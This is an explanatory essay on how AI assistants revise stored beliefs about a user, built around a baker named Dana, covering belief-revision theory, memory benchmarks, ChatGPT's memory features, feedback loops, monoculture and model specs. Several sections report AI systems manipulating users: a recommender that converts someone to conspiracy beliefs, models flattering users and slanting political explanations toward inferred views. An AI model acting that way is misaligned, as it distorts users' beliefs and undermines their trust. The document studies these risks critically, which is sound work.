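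Contraction, which is easy to overlook, means removing a belief without asserting the opposite (*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, 2026). If Dana says she never meant that forecasts are worthless, the assistant should delete its record that she believes this, but it has no reason to store that she trusts forecasts.

The theory also shows why the basis of a belief matters. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for steel and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately. Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When both learn that the party is against the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it and Bob no longer does. Their beliefs were the same beforehand, so no one could have told from a list of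 those beliefs that they would react differently.

A memory store that keeps only conclusions has no record of which ones to withdraw when the facts behind them change. If the assistant stored that Dana has coeliac disease and inferred that she can't taste her own bread, deleting the diagnosis should also remove the inference. *PACMI* (2026) uses provenance to do this, withdrawing memories that depend on one that new evidence has invalidated. Its test has 100 cases, each with a chain of three memories in which the first supports the second and the third uses the second. Each case also includes a related memory that is still valid, so a system can fail by deleting too much. The questions cover the past as well as the present, because an assistant may still need to know what used to be true.

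In standard AGM, a reasoner always accepts new information, even when it contradicts existing beliefs. That would be a bad rule for an assistant, since the new information may be a joke, a misreading or someone else's question. In later versions of the theory, the reasoner can reject a new sentence, accept only part of it, or protect a core of beliefs from revision. Dana's assistant might protect the belief that she is allergic to penicillin in this way, and require more than a passing remark before removing it.

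The assistant also has to allow for exceptions, because a rule of thumb can be sound without covering every case. If it treated "prefers trials" as true of every decision, the user would refute the rule by signing the lease. Korpusik, Łukaszewicz and Madalińska-Bugaj's *Revising Structured Knowledge Bases* separates observations from general knowledge, some of which allows exceptions. An assistant built this way would store the lease as an observation and keep the rule unchanged until similar observations accumulated.

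### Revising a belief and updating it

AGM describes learning more about a world that stays the same. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992) argued in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* that changes in the world itself require a different operation, which they called *update*.

*Relevance in Belief Update* (Aravanis, 2021) sets out their best-known example in full. From the door of a dim room, we can tell that either a book or a magazine is on the table, but not which. We then tell a robot to make sure the book is on the floor. Under AGM, the new fact that the book is not on the table is consistent with what we believed, so we add it and conclude that the magazine is on the table. But if the book was on the table, moving it left the table empty.

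The assistant could make the same mistake with Dana. Suppose it knows that she buys flour from one of two mills, but not which. If she says she has never used the northern mill, the assistant can conclude that she uses the southern one. But if she says the northern mill closed yesterday, it can't conclude that, because she may have just lost her supplier. When it learns of an event like this, the assistant has to consider each way things might have been beforehand and work out what the event would have changed in each case.

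The formal rules for updating have problems too. Aravanis proves that some procedures obey all of Katsuno and Mendelzon's rules and still put the magazine on the table. He adds a requirement that an update leave unchanged whatever the new information doesn't concern. *A knowledge-based framework for belief change, part II* (1994) objects that Katsuno and Mendelzon's notion of update depends on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI. For a designer, the useful part is the distinction between a correction and a change. A correction applies to the past as well as the present, so the assistant needs to check its past conclusions, while a change applies only from a certain date.

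### Eight of ten at work, one of five in medicine

Most evidence about a heuristic is a matter of degree. Suppose Dana chose the reversible option in 8 of 10 business decisions and 1 of 5 health decisions, and each decision offered a real choice. Putting them all together gives:

*(8 + 1) ÷ (10 + 5) = 60%*

This figure is too low for business and too high for health, and a single line such as "usually prefers reversible options" would hide it.

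The difference between the two domains is probably real, though it could be luck. If her nine reversible choices had fallen at random among the fifteen decisions, one or none would have been about health roughly 5% of the time. Five health decisions are still too few to establish that her true rate for health is exactly 20%.

A better method is partial pooling, which here means keeping business at 80% and starting health from the business figure, but giving that starting point little weight. If it counts for as much as two health decisions, the estimate for health is:

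*(1 + 2 × 0.8) ÷ (5 + 2) = 2.6 ÷ 7 ≈ 37%*

The weight of two is a judgement about how much Dana's business decisions reveal about her medical ones. With a weight of zero, the estimate would be 20%. With a weight of ten, it would be 60%, the same as under full pooling. Full pooling therefore assumes that a decision about bread is as informative about her health choices as a decision about her health.

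This repair is right only if the domain explains the difference. If all five health decisions came after all ten business ones, Dana may have become more decisive everywhere, and the 80% for business would be out of date too. If the health decisions all concerned the same growth, they might be a single exception. A few recent decisions about the bakery would help the assistant distinguish these explanations, so it needs to record the date and domain of each case.

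### How ChatGPT keeps its memories current

OpenAI calls its method for keeping a user model up to date *dreaming*. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's original saved memories feature wrote memories only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. These memories tended to become outdated. OpenAI told users that the memories could also contradict one another, and Thurrott quotes its example of "I'm training for a marathon" alongside "I sprained my ankle".

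In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that drew on past chats as well as the saved list. The version it began rolling out in June 2026 works roughly this way.

1. **Synthesize.** Outside the conversation, the system combines information from many chats, including details that the user never asked it to save.
2. **Update.** It revises what it has stored as time passes. "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026", and requests for a takeaway go back to using the user's home town.
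3. **Summarize.** A memory summary page shows the highlights. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes it as a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel.
4. **Correct.** The user can edit the summary, add to it, or give instructions on what ChatGPT should bring up and when.

OpenAI ran three evaluations. The first uses requests that depend on a fact about the user, such as which flash would fit their camera. The second tests whether answers respect preferences and constraints, such as by suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian. The third uses questions whose right answer depends on how much time has passed. The Decoder reports most of the scores, and razomua.media's *ChatGPT Now "Dreams" in the Background* gives the 2025 figure for preferences.

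| Evaluation | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The saved memories of 2024 had scored 41.5% on facts and 31.4% on preferences, so the newer method is a large improvement on both. For a trip with a return date, it correctly keeps the old fact, changes it to the past tense, and stops treating it as current.

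But OpenAI's examples are all facts, tastes and dates. None is a belief about the world or a heuristic, so the scores don't show whether dreaming could handle Dana's views on forecasters. An assistant can tell from a calendar that a July trip is over by August, but not that Dana has come to trust her accountant's forecasts while still distrusting everyone else's. The evaluations also reward an answer for using the right memory, so an assistant could score well on all three and still apply the bakery rule to surgery, or replace a rule when it should have narrowed it.

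The user's controls work better for some corrections than others. Editing the summary works well when an item is wrong or the user's situation has changed. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to an item less often but does not delete its source, so it may hide a wrong belief without correcting it. To limit where an item applies, the user has to write an instruction. Dana might not notice that one is needed, because OpenAI says that the summary leaves out some details and that the list of sources under an answer may not show everything that shaped it.

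### Tests in which the user changes

People rarely announce that a preference is out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 cases in which a later remark invalidates an earlier memory without mentioning it. For example, a user who cycles to work every day says months later that they have broken a leg. The assistant should then stop planning cycle commutes, even though the user didn't mention cycling again.

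Each case has three questions. One asks directly whether the old belief still holds. Another assumes that it does, such as a request for a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The third is an ordinary request, such as a commute plan for the week. The best model got 55.2% right overall. Models often accepted the outdated assumption in a question, and they had trouble when a change in one part of the user's life affected another. They also often retrieved the new information but didn't act on it.

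"Invalidates" is too strong a word for some of the conflicts. An injured leg heals, so the assistant should suspend the cycling memory rather than delete it. In another example, a user who lives in Portland finds a desert scorpion in their boot, and the answer marked correct is that they have moved, though they might be on holiday. Experts validated the cases, but an assistant that drew such conclusions about Dana without asking would sometimes be wrong.

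*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests models on preferences that change because of events in a user's life. In the opening example, a user who likes philosophical questions becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice. Each of the 4,245 questions offers five possible replies, and when a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually suits the old preference. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8%.

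When the models were wrong, they chose the outdated reply 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. They did only 2.7 points worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. The old preference therefore had a real but small effect in the main test, where most errors had other causes. The effect was stronger in a set filtered less strictly for difficulty, where 54% of wrong answers were the outdated one.

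In a follow-up on 200 questions, Li and colleagues gave two newer models only the relevant conversations, so the models didn't have to search for them. GPT-6 Astra scored 27% and a Gemini 4 model 58%, no better than with the full six months of conversations. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised the scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. The models had the evidence but didn't infer the change from it, much as the older models in HugAgent tended to predict that people's beliefs would stay the same.

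Ordinary memory tools didn't help. When preferences had changed, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52% when it read everything and between 40% and 43% when it read ten retrieved messages. One search method found the conversation about the life event less often than a random draw would have, because someone who mentions a promotion doesn't mention how they like advice. The two newer models did even worse when they first wrote notes, despite instructions to record changed preferences.

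After a big event, an assistant should ask the user whether their preferences have changed before it revises its user model, since one plain sentence from the user helps so much. For the same project, 160 people rated their own preferences over 13 weeks, including six that they thought a planned event might affect. Only 17.5% of the events were followed by a large shift, which the researchers defined as two to five of the six ratings moving by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that movement may be ordinary inconsistency in how people rate themselves. An assistant that assumed a large shift after every promotion or illness would be wrong far more often than right.

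Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern in social media activity. They analyzed 1,554 interests over time, and people kept returning to 77% of them. Others faded, and some appeared in short bursts that could mean either a passing need or the start of a lasting interest. GPT-5.5 with a written memory was best at tracking changes, scoring 79.9%, but its rate of using the outdated preference was still 25.7%.

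Recent tests have also begun to include conditions on when a preference applies. In *EvoArena* (2026), a preference can be updated up to five times, and some updates apply only in certain contexts or for a limited time. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) ties each preference to a particular person, context and time. Systems that searched their memory rarely supplied the right preference when the agent needed it. Memory kept in files led to better choices, but the agent then applied preferences in contexts where they didn't belong, treating a domain difference as a general trait.

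### When a guess produces its own evidence

An assistant's evidence about a user is partly a result of its own recommendations. Suppose it predicts that a user named Dana will want the cautious option, so it recommends that one. She accepts, perhaps because she is tired or because the assistant put the other option in its last paragraph. The assistant then stores her acceptance as further evidence that she is cautious.

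Suppose that, with both options set out evenly, Dana would choose the reversible one in 20% of medical decisions. Suppose also that she takes whatever the assistant recommends 60% of the time and decides for herself in the rest. An assistant that put all her past decisions together believes the figure is 60%, so it recommends the reversible option every time. She will then choose it in this share of cases:

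*0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 68%*

After 20 more medical decisions, the assistant's estimate would be about 65%. This would be less accurate than its earlier estimate, even though it would be based on more than twice as much evidence.

The loop also makes the more careful assistant exaggerate Dana's tendency, even though it guessed the direction correctly. It starts from 37% and so recommends the other option, and Dana then chooses the reversible one only 8% of the time. After 20 decisions the assistant's estimate is about 16%, and it will keep falling towards 8%.

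Some evidence suggests that people come to prefer a model's choice over their own. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025), people made decisions about access permissions and then saw what a personalized model had decided and why. In the 195 cases where the person had disagreed with the model and gave feedback, the feedback favoured the model 107 times (55%). The model may have noticed something that people had missed, or its explanation may have persuaded them; the count doesn't show which. Either way, an assistant that stored only the final verdict would record a preference that the person had not expressed when deciding alone.

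Most memory tests can't detect this loop because they use histories written in advance, in which the assistant's behaviour has no effect on the user. *Why Bother Me Again?* is an exception, since the preferences an agent learns about come from the consequences of its actions.

### Preferences that an assistant can influence

So far, Dana's real preference has stayed at 20% and only the estimate has gone wrong. But the recommendations might also change what she wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by extending a standard model of decision-making in which a fixed *reward function* scores every outcome. In their version, the score depends on the person's current state of mind, which the AI's actions can change.

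Their simplest example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some anyway, he rates the experience at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later dose at +100. Over three rounds the total is:

*−100 + 100 + 100 = 100*

If there are more than two rounds, a system that maximizes Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him, even without any intent to deceive. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks over time have much the same objective.

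Using the person's original preferences instead creates a different problem, which Carroll and colleagues call *reward lock-in*. If Bob already believed the theories when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing them to him and keep him from changing. They also describe Charlie, who starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. A therapy chatbot trained on his initial preferences might encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

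Lock-in is the greater danger for an assistant that relies on a stored user model. Dana's distrust of forecasts might fade by itself if she kept seeing good ones. If her assistant plays down forecasts because it remembers her distrust, she will see fewer of them, and the stored belief will stay accurate partly because the assistant acted on it.

It is also unclear whether a user's earlier or later preference should count. Alice, another of their examples, asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that and order a burger. Calling the order a change of preference or an exception doesn't settle which request the assistant should follow, because Alice made the first one to bind herself later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for an AI whose user can change. Each one either rewards the AI for influencing the user in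 ways that seem undesirable or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable action. These results are about simplified models, so they don't show how often real assistants change people, but they do count against expecting a formula to settle which preference to follow. The researchers still hope assistants can be acceptable without one, since people help each other without a theory of changing selves.

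### Keeping the evidence clean

Designers have several ways to weaken the loop, though the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

To separate what Dana said from what the assistant inferred or caused, each stored decision should show whether she stated a preference, chose between evenly presented options, or accepted a recommendation. The assistant can then give acceptances little weight. A rejected recommendation is stronger evidence, because she had to go against the suggestion. These labels help only if later steps preserve them. The General User Model's revision step can drop the circumstances behind a claim, so a similar step could also drop a label such as "accepted our suggestion".

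**Items should expire, but not all at the same rate.** OpenAI's gains on staying current suggest that updating for elapsed time works when an item has a natural end. Age is a poor guide for the rest. In HorizonBench, models still favoured outdated preferences when the user had expressed the preference in question within the previous two weeks, and giving Claude Opus 4.5 only the ten most recent messages lowered its score by 9 points. Most of the interests that Jiang and colleagues tracked were lasting, so a short expiry date would discard them. After some months or a major event, it is safer for the assistant to check a heuristic before relying on it again.

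**The assistant can sometimes leave personalization out.** If it presented the options evenly in 4 of those 20 medical decisions, and counted only those 4, its estimate would move from 37% to about 31%, towards the true 20% instead of past it. This method is slow but unbiased. Users may lose little, since the people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* liked answers written without memory about as much as those written with it. Designers should always leave personalization out of serious decisions such as surgery, where Dana needs an even account of the options anyway.

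**The assistant should ask the user to review its model of them.** The jump in HorizonBench after one explicit sentence suggests that a clear correction helps a great deal. People may also be willing to do more of this work than designers assume. *Promptile* (2026), a tool for recovering and reusing parts of past prompts, found that participants treated their preferred phrasings and recurring requirements as worth keeping. It concludes that people should be able to see and control such preferences when they are being used. That is also when Dana is most likely to notice a bakery rule in a medical answer.

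Review has its own weakness, because users may believe a profile simply because it is worded confidently. If the summary page describes Dana as cautious and inclined to keep her options open, she may well accept the description without questioning it. She would have a better chance to disagree if the assistant showed her the five medical decisions and asked what they have in common.

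## Judging the risk when one person's outlook guides many decisions

Most of the mistakes described so far affect one answer at a time, and mainly Dana. But an agent can apply the same stored line to hundreds of choices before she looks at any of them, and the results may affect other people. The risk then depends on who those people are and on whether the mistakes tend to happen together.

### Three meanings of scale

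People who worry about "one person's worldview at scale" can mean quite different things.

| What happens | Example | Whose decisions go wrong together |
|---|---|---|
| One user's model guides many actions | Dana's agent orders flour, sets prices, answers customers and books her appointments | Dana's, in several parts of her life |
| One person's model serves other people | Dana sells an assistant that advises 50 other bakeries as she would | Those of all 50 bakeries |
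| Everyone gets an assistant that reflects their own outlook | Each voter in Dana's town asks a personal assistant about the ballot measure | Each voter's own, with less in common between voters |

One user's rule can guide many of an AI tool's actions. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, the researcher Illingworth (2026) describes telling an AI tool to bring him only peer-reviewed work. Much of the most useful material in his field then began to appear as preprints and white papers from AI companies, and for months the tool left it out. He saw no error message, because the tool was doing what he had asked. Colleagues kept emailing him papers it should have found, but he took this as a sign of how well connected he was until he read his memory file.

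This is one person's account of one kind of task, so it shows how a long run of bad decisions can go unnoticed, but not how common the problem is. Each bad decision only left a paper off a list, which made it easy to miss. A stored trait can also affect decisions that have little to do with a research feed. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, memories of everyday traits such as impatience changed the safety settings that agents chose.

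Shared ChatGPT projects let one person's model serve others in a modest way, since a preference Dana typed could shape the advice an employee gets. The patient preference predictor proposed by Earp and colleagues would go much further, because doctors and relatives would act on its predictions about someone who could no longer object. A manager's AI stand-in that approves leave requests would fall between the two. In each case, the people who receive the decision may not know whose outlook shaped it.

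Assistants that reflect their users are already an ordinary consumer product. In May 2026, Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* reported that ChatGPT's new default model would draw on more of each user's context, starting with paying users on the web.

### A thousand decisions and one rule

Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 decisions, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the mistakes are independent, as they might be if 1,000 unconnected people each made one decision, the average number of errors is:

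*1,000 × 0.1 = 100*

The standard deviation is:

*√(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = √90 ≈ 9.5*

The total will therefore be between about 81 and 119 in roughly 95% of cases.

Now suppose the assistant makes all 1,000 decisions with one rule, which has a 10% chance of being wrong everywhere. The average is still 100 errors, but the standard deviation is now:

*1,000 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 300*

Nine times out of ten there are no errors, and one time in ten all 1,000 decisions are wrong. This averages out to 100 errors, though the actual number is always either 0 or 1,000.

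Most assistants are somewhere between these extremes. If *n* is the number of decisions, *p* is the chance of an error and *ρ* is the correlation between any two errors, the standard deviation is:

*√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))*

| Correlation between errors | Average errors | Standard deviation | Independent decisions that would leave the error rate equally uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
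| 0 | 100 | 9.5 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 31 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 95 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 212 | 2 |
| 1 | 100 | 300 | 1 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between errors makes the error rate over 1,000 decisions about as hard to predict as the rate over ten independent ones. A designer who tests an assistant on 1,000 of Dana's decisions may therefore have much less evidence than 1,000 independent decisions would provide.

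Limiting a rule's scope also reduces the errors it can cause if it is wrong, which is useful when nobody yet knows whether the rule is good. Suppose the assistant may apply Dana's rule to only 300 of the 1,000 decisions, and makes the rest independently. If the rule is wrong, she can expect about 370 errors (300 from the rule and 70 from the rest) instead of 1,000.

Whether the spread matters depends on the total cost of the mistakes. Dana can absorb the loss on 100 badly priced loaves over a year, but 1,000 in one week might leave her unable to pay her suppliers.

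One advantage of a shared rule is that if it is wrong, checking almost any decision that used it can reveal the problem, and one correction fixes them all. With independent mistakes, a reviewer has to find each one separately. But the reviewer must be able to recognise the mistake in time. Dana sees by Saturday that a loaf hasn't sold, while a bad pension rule could go unnoticed for twenty years. Illingworth could have checked every paper on his list without finding anything wrong, because the mistakes were papers missing from it. Even a regular review may miss a bad rule if the assistant's own recommendations produce the evidence that seems to confirm it.

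### When everyone borrows the same good judge

Suppose Dana is better at hiring than the other bakers in town, and they start using her assistant to rank applicants. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that the town might still not end up with better bakers.

Kleinberg and Raghavan use *monoculture* to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The usual worry, borrowed from farming, is that one unexpected shock could harm them all, as it could ruin every field of an identical crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that harm is possible even without a shock.

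In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can either rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate shared ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the shared ranking, the second firm must take that ranking's second choice. If they rank separately, the second firm chooses from the remaining candidates using its own independent ranking.

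This can go wrong. Suppose two bakeries each need to hire one person, and three people apply. Two of the applicants are good bakers, each worth 10 to a bakery, and the third is worth 0.

- **Dana's rules** always put one of the good bakers first, but they put the poor baker second, perhaps because he answers interview questions the way she would.
- **Each bakery's own judgement** puts a good baker first 60% of the time and makes the same mistake about second place. The other 40% of the time, it puts the poor baker first.

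Which good baker ranks higher is a matter of chance, separately for each ranking. The table shows what a bakery gets on average.

| | The other bakery uses Dana's rules | The other bakery uses its own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **This bakery uses Dana's rules** | 5.0 | 8.5 |
| **This bakery uses its own judgement** | 4.5 | 5.9 |

Each bakery does better by using Dana's rules, whatever the other does, so both will use them. They then average 5.0 each, compared with 5.9 if both judged for themselves. One of them always hires the poor baker when both use Dana's rules. If they judge separately, they sometimes disagree about who is best, so they hire both good bakers 18% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5).

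Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem has two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings put different candidates first, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. A firm hiring second must also do better when the firm hiring first ranks less accurately. Then, however accurate the firms' private judgements are, there is a more accurate shared ranking that both would rationally adopt, even though it would leave them worse off together.

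The theorem shows that this can happen, not that it usually does. If Dana's rules also got second place right, both bakeries would hire good bakers and the town would gain. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most a hiring market with shared advice can lose, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. It leaves open whether this holds in several other models of monoculture. A reviewer therefore shouldn't assume that shared judgement lowers quality, or that a better adviser improves results for everyone.

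Overall welfare can also look good while one applicant does very badly. Suppose ten bakeries each have a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good baker. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they share one ranking that rejects the same people everywhere, the chance is 10%. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports that language models' correlated biases lead to unequal rates of exclusion across the hiring system.

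Assistants from different companies may not judge independently, because models with common components may make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares how closely models agree with one another and how closely they agree with the right answer. A reviewer could make the same comparison across Dana's 50 bakeries. If the advice for each shop resembles the advice for other shops more than it fits that shop's own sales, the assistant is probably repeating Dana's outlook instead of responding to local conditions.

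### An assistant for every outlook

Giving each person a separate user model should reduce this kind of monoculture. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, examine what happens when a model adapts to individual users instead of treating everyone alike. An ordinary language model estimates how likely each next word is, given the words before it:

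*p(next word | previous words)*

They think of a personalized model as also taking the user into account:

*p(next word | previous words, user)*

Two people can then send the same message and get different answers. This could be better than letting a few developers and feedback from typically fewer than 100 people set the standard for everyone, which Kirk and colleagues call the "tyranny of the crowdworker". Their example is an earlier model that described a wedding mainly in Western terms. An assistant with information about its user could start from that person's customs.

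Personalization should make mistakes less correlated between people but more correlated across each person's decisions. Dana and her neighbour will be wrong about different things, but Dana may now be wrong about her pension, her operation and her vote for the same reason.

Millions of people also share the same underlying model. On 29 October 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, OpenAI reduced overly flattering language in the GPT-6 model on its free and cheapest plans, and left the main model on its Plus and Pro plans unchanged. If an assistant agrees too readily, the same fault affects all its users, even though each hears a different opinion confirmed.

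Kirk and colleagues worry that a personalized model will confirm what each user already thinks and so make society more divided. Several things have to happen before assistants create *echo chambers*, in which people mostly encounter their own opinions.

1. The assistant works out the user's view.
2. Its answers lean towards that view.
3. The user sees less opposing evidence and becomes more certain, or comes to think that more people agree.
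4. Enough users do this for groups to drift apart.

Jain and colleagues found direct evidence for the first two steps. In their tests, models' political explanations moved towards users' views when the models could infer them. Dana and her neighbour could each read a reasonable explanation of the ballot measure and arrive at the town meeting with different facts. The PersistBench results on memory-induced sycophancy also suggest that stored beliefs can distort answers on subjects other than politics.

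The evidence for the last two steps is weaker. Kirk and colleagues rely mainly on comparisons with social media, where people see more of what they already agree with and overestimate how popular their opinions are. An assistant could do better than a social media feed because it can present the other side in the same answer, and the user can ask for more. But it could also do worse, because it gives one fluent answer instead of posts from many people, and the user can't see what that answer leaves out.

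Some evidence also counts against a general effect. Jain and colleagues saw no such movement when a model couldn't infer the student's view. Their study also measured the models' explanations, not whether the students changed their minds. Kirk and colleagues note that a model can adapt to someone's culture and still present several points of view. A better test would randomly assign people a personalized or an ordinary assistant for several months, then compare what the two groups believe and what they think their neighbours believe.

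To limit the dangers, Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of rules. Each tier must stay within the one above it.

- **The law** rules out some personalization entirely, such as a model that incites genocide or produces child abuse material.
- **The organisation** that provides the model sets further limits. One company might allow a strongly partisan assistant, while another permits only more centrist positions.
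- **The user** decides everything else, such as the style and complexity of answers and what the assistant remembers.

These tiers work well for offensive or dangerous content, which mainly endangers other people. They are less useful for Dana, because no law forbids an assistant to adopt her low opinion of forecasts, and a company might not think to forbid it either. Kirk and colleagues put style in the user's tier because it poses few risks to others, but it can still put the user at risk, as Dana's preference for short answers does. A rule about accuracy would have to apply to every tier.

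### The case for a faithful deputy

People have long let others act for them, and a good deputy applies the outlook of the person they act for. If Dana leaves her manager in charge for two weeks, she expects the manager to choose suppliers much as she would. A manager who ignored her priorities would have to apply different ones, which would not be neutral.

If an assistant drops what it knows about Dana's values, it falls back on whatever its developer trained into the model, as the trustee models in *From Delegates to Trustees* tended to do on contested issues. Resetting assistants this way could therefore let one company's outlook, rather than each user's own, guide many people's decisions.

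The developer's outlook is at least partly public. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave, as a reference people can use to understand and criticise its approach. Other people can't read Dana's user model. This hardly matters while the assistant works only for her, but it is a serious problem for a baker in another town who is following her rules without knowing what they are.

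The argument for fidelity is strongest for values, because an assistant can learn only from Dana whether she would rather keep all her staff or earn more. It is much weaker for beliefs about the world. Even a loyal deputy should tell her that survival figures are more reliable than a consultant's guess about pastry sales.

A human deputy is also slower and has more chances to notice that something is wrong. Dana's manager makes perhaps a few dozen decisions a day, meets the customers and can ring her if an instruction no longer makes sense. Illingworth's tool exactly followed a rule he would have dropped if anyone had asked him about it.

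Matching Dana's judgment is also no longer the right standard when the assistant works for someone else. If she sells her advice to 50 bakeries through the assistant, each owner needs advice that suits their own shop, savings and tolerance for risk, even if the product is sold as an exact copy of her judgment.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec is meant to let a model adapt to the user without misleading them. The October 2025 version ranks instructions by authority (OpenAI, 2025). Root rules come first, and nobody in a conversation can override them. The system, developer and user levels follow, and guidelines come last.

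The bottom two levels, user-level defaults and guidelines, matter most for memory. Hints, including a user's history, can override guidelines, but only an explicit instruction can change a user-level default. "Do not lie" and "Assume an objective point of view" are both user-level defaults. A stored preference for short answers can therefore change how an assistant writes, but the assistant may not play down Dana's survival figures because of her remarks about consultants. The honesty rule also covers leaving out information that would materially change someone's understanding. Dana could still explicitly ask for the best case against having the operation.

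OpenAI kept these levels in a large revision of its Model Spec in 2026. The new version, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced on 29 October, is organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimizing harm. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the order of authority is fundamentally unchanged. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a new section on context and memory, with rules directly relevant to Dana.

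- The model should not use a memory "merely because it is available". It should weigh the benefit against the risk that the memory is out of date, misunderstood or meant for a different audience.
- It should not treat a single request as a lasting preference unless the user says so, and it should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred.
- An inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority.
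- When a situation is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be costly, the model should state its assumption or ask. An agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a supplier's bank details change.
- If the user asks how the model used their context, it should answer fully and accurately.

The section also covers what the model reveals about a user to other people. In one example, a user has told the model she is pregnant, and it must not reveal this when drafting a message to her colleagues. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The pregnancy example does have an obvious answer. A harder example would be Dana asking about share prices, because her distrust of forecasts is partly justified there.

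A passage that Mowshowitz quotes is more useful for AI stand-ins. Under it, the model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. By that standard, a stand-in that correctly predicts Dana would approve a week's leave still doesn't have her approval, unless she has authorised it to decide such requests.

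According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an earlier revision in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which is relevant whenever a stored belief is wrong. But these documents describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Cahyono's results and PersistBench show how much actual behaviour can differ from what is intended.

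Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude with the Spec's principles and rules of action. Good character might help a model in situations that nobody wrote a rule for, but specific rules are easier for an outsider to test. A reviewer can check whether an inferred preference overrode an instruction, but would need to read many answers to judge whether a model is showing good character.

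### Four checks for a reviewer

A reviewer should first identify everyone the assistant's decisions affect, including people who never use it. For Dana's agent, that means staff, customers and suppliers as well as Dana. The reviewer should also work out how many decisions the assistant could make before anyone noticed a mistake. At 40 decisions a day, a bad rule could affect 1,200 decisions between monthly reviews, but only 280 between weekly ones.

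A reviewer should also check **who agreed, and to what**. Dana may have agreed to let an assistant remember her habits, but her employees may not have agreed to let those habits decide their holidays. If she licenses her user model to other bakeries, she should know which parts they receive, and their owners should know whose judgement they are getting. Either side may later withdraw consent. The Global Memory Workshop leaves open how withdrawal should take effect across connected tools and institutions, so a reviewer should ask what happens to copies of the user model.

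The reviewer must also find out **whether anyone can inspect the rule**. Reading the memory store is a good start, but a harmless-looking line can have large effects. Asking the assistant to list its rules may not be enough either, and Illingworth reports that doing so would have missed his. A more reliable test is to take 100 past decisions, rerun each without the stored item, and count how many change. If 30 do, the item probably changes about 20% to 40% of such decisions. The comparison should include what the assistant rejected as well as what it chose, or it would miss a case like Illingworth's.

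Finally, the reviewer should establish **who can overrule the assistant**. An employee who is refused leave needs to be able to appeal to a person with the authority to change the decision. Dana needs to be able to stop the agent immediately, as well as edit a note that it may read later. The workshop warns that mistakes in a shared memory could spread across systems, and suggests measuring how easily someone can repair them. A reviewer can do this before launch by planting a false entry, correcting it, and timing how long every connected assistant takes to stop using it. Dana can't yet overrule her user model if a bakery in another town is still getting the old advice a week after the correction.
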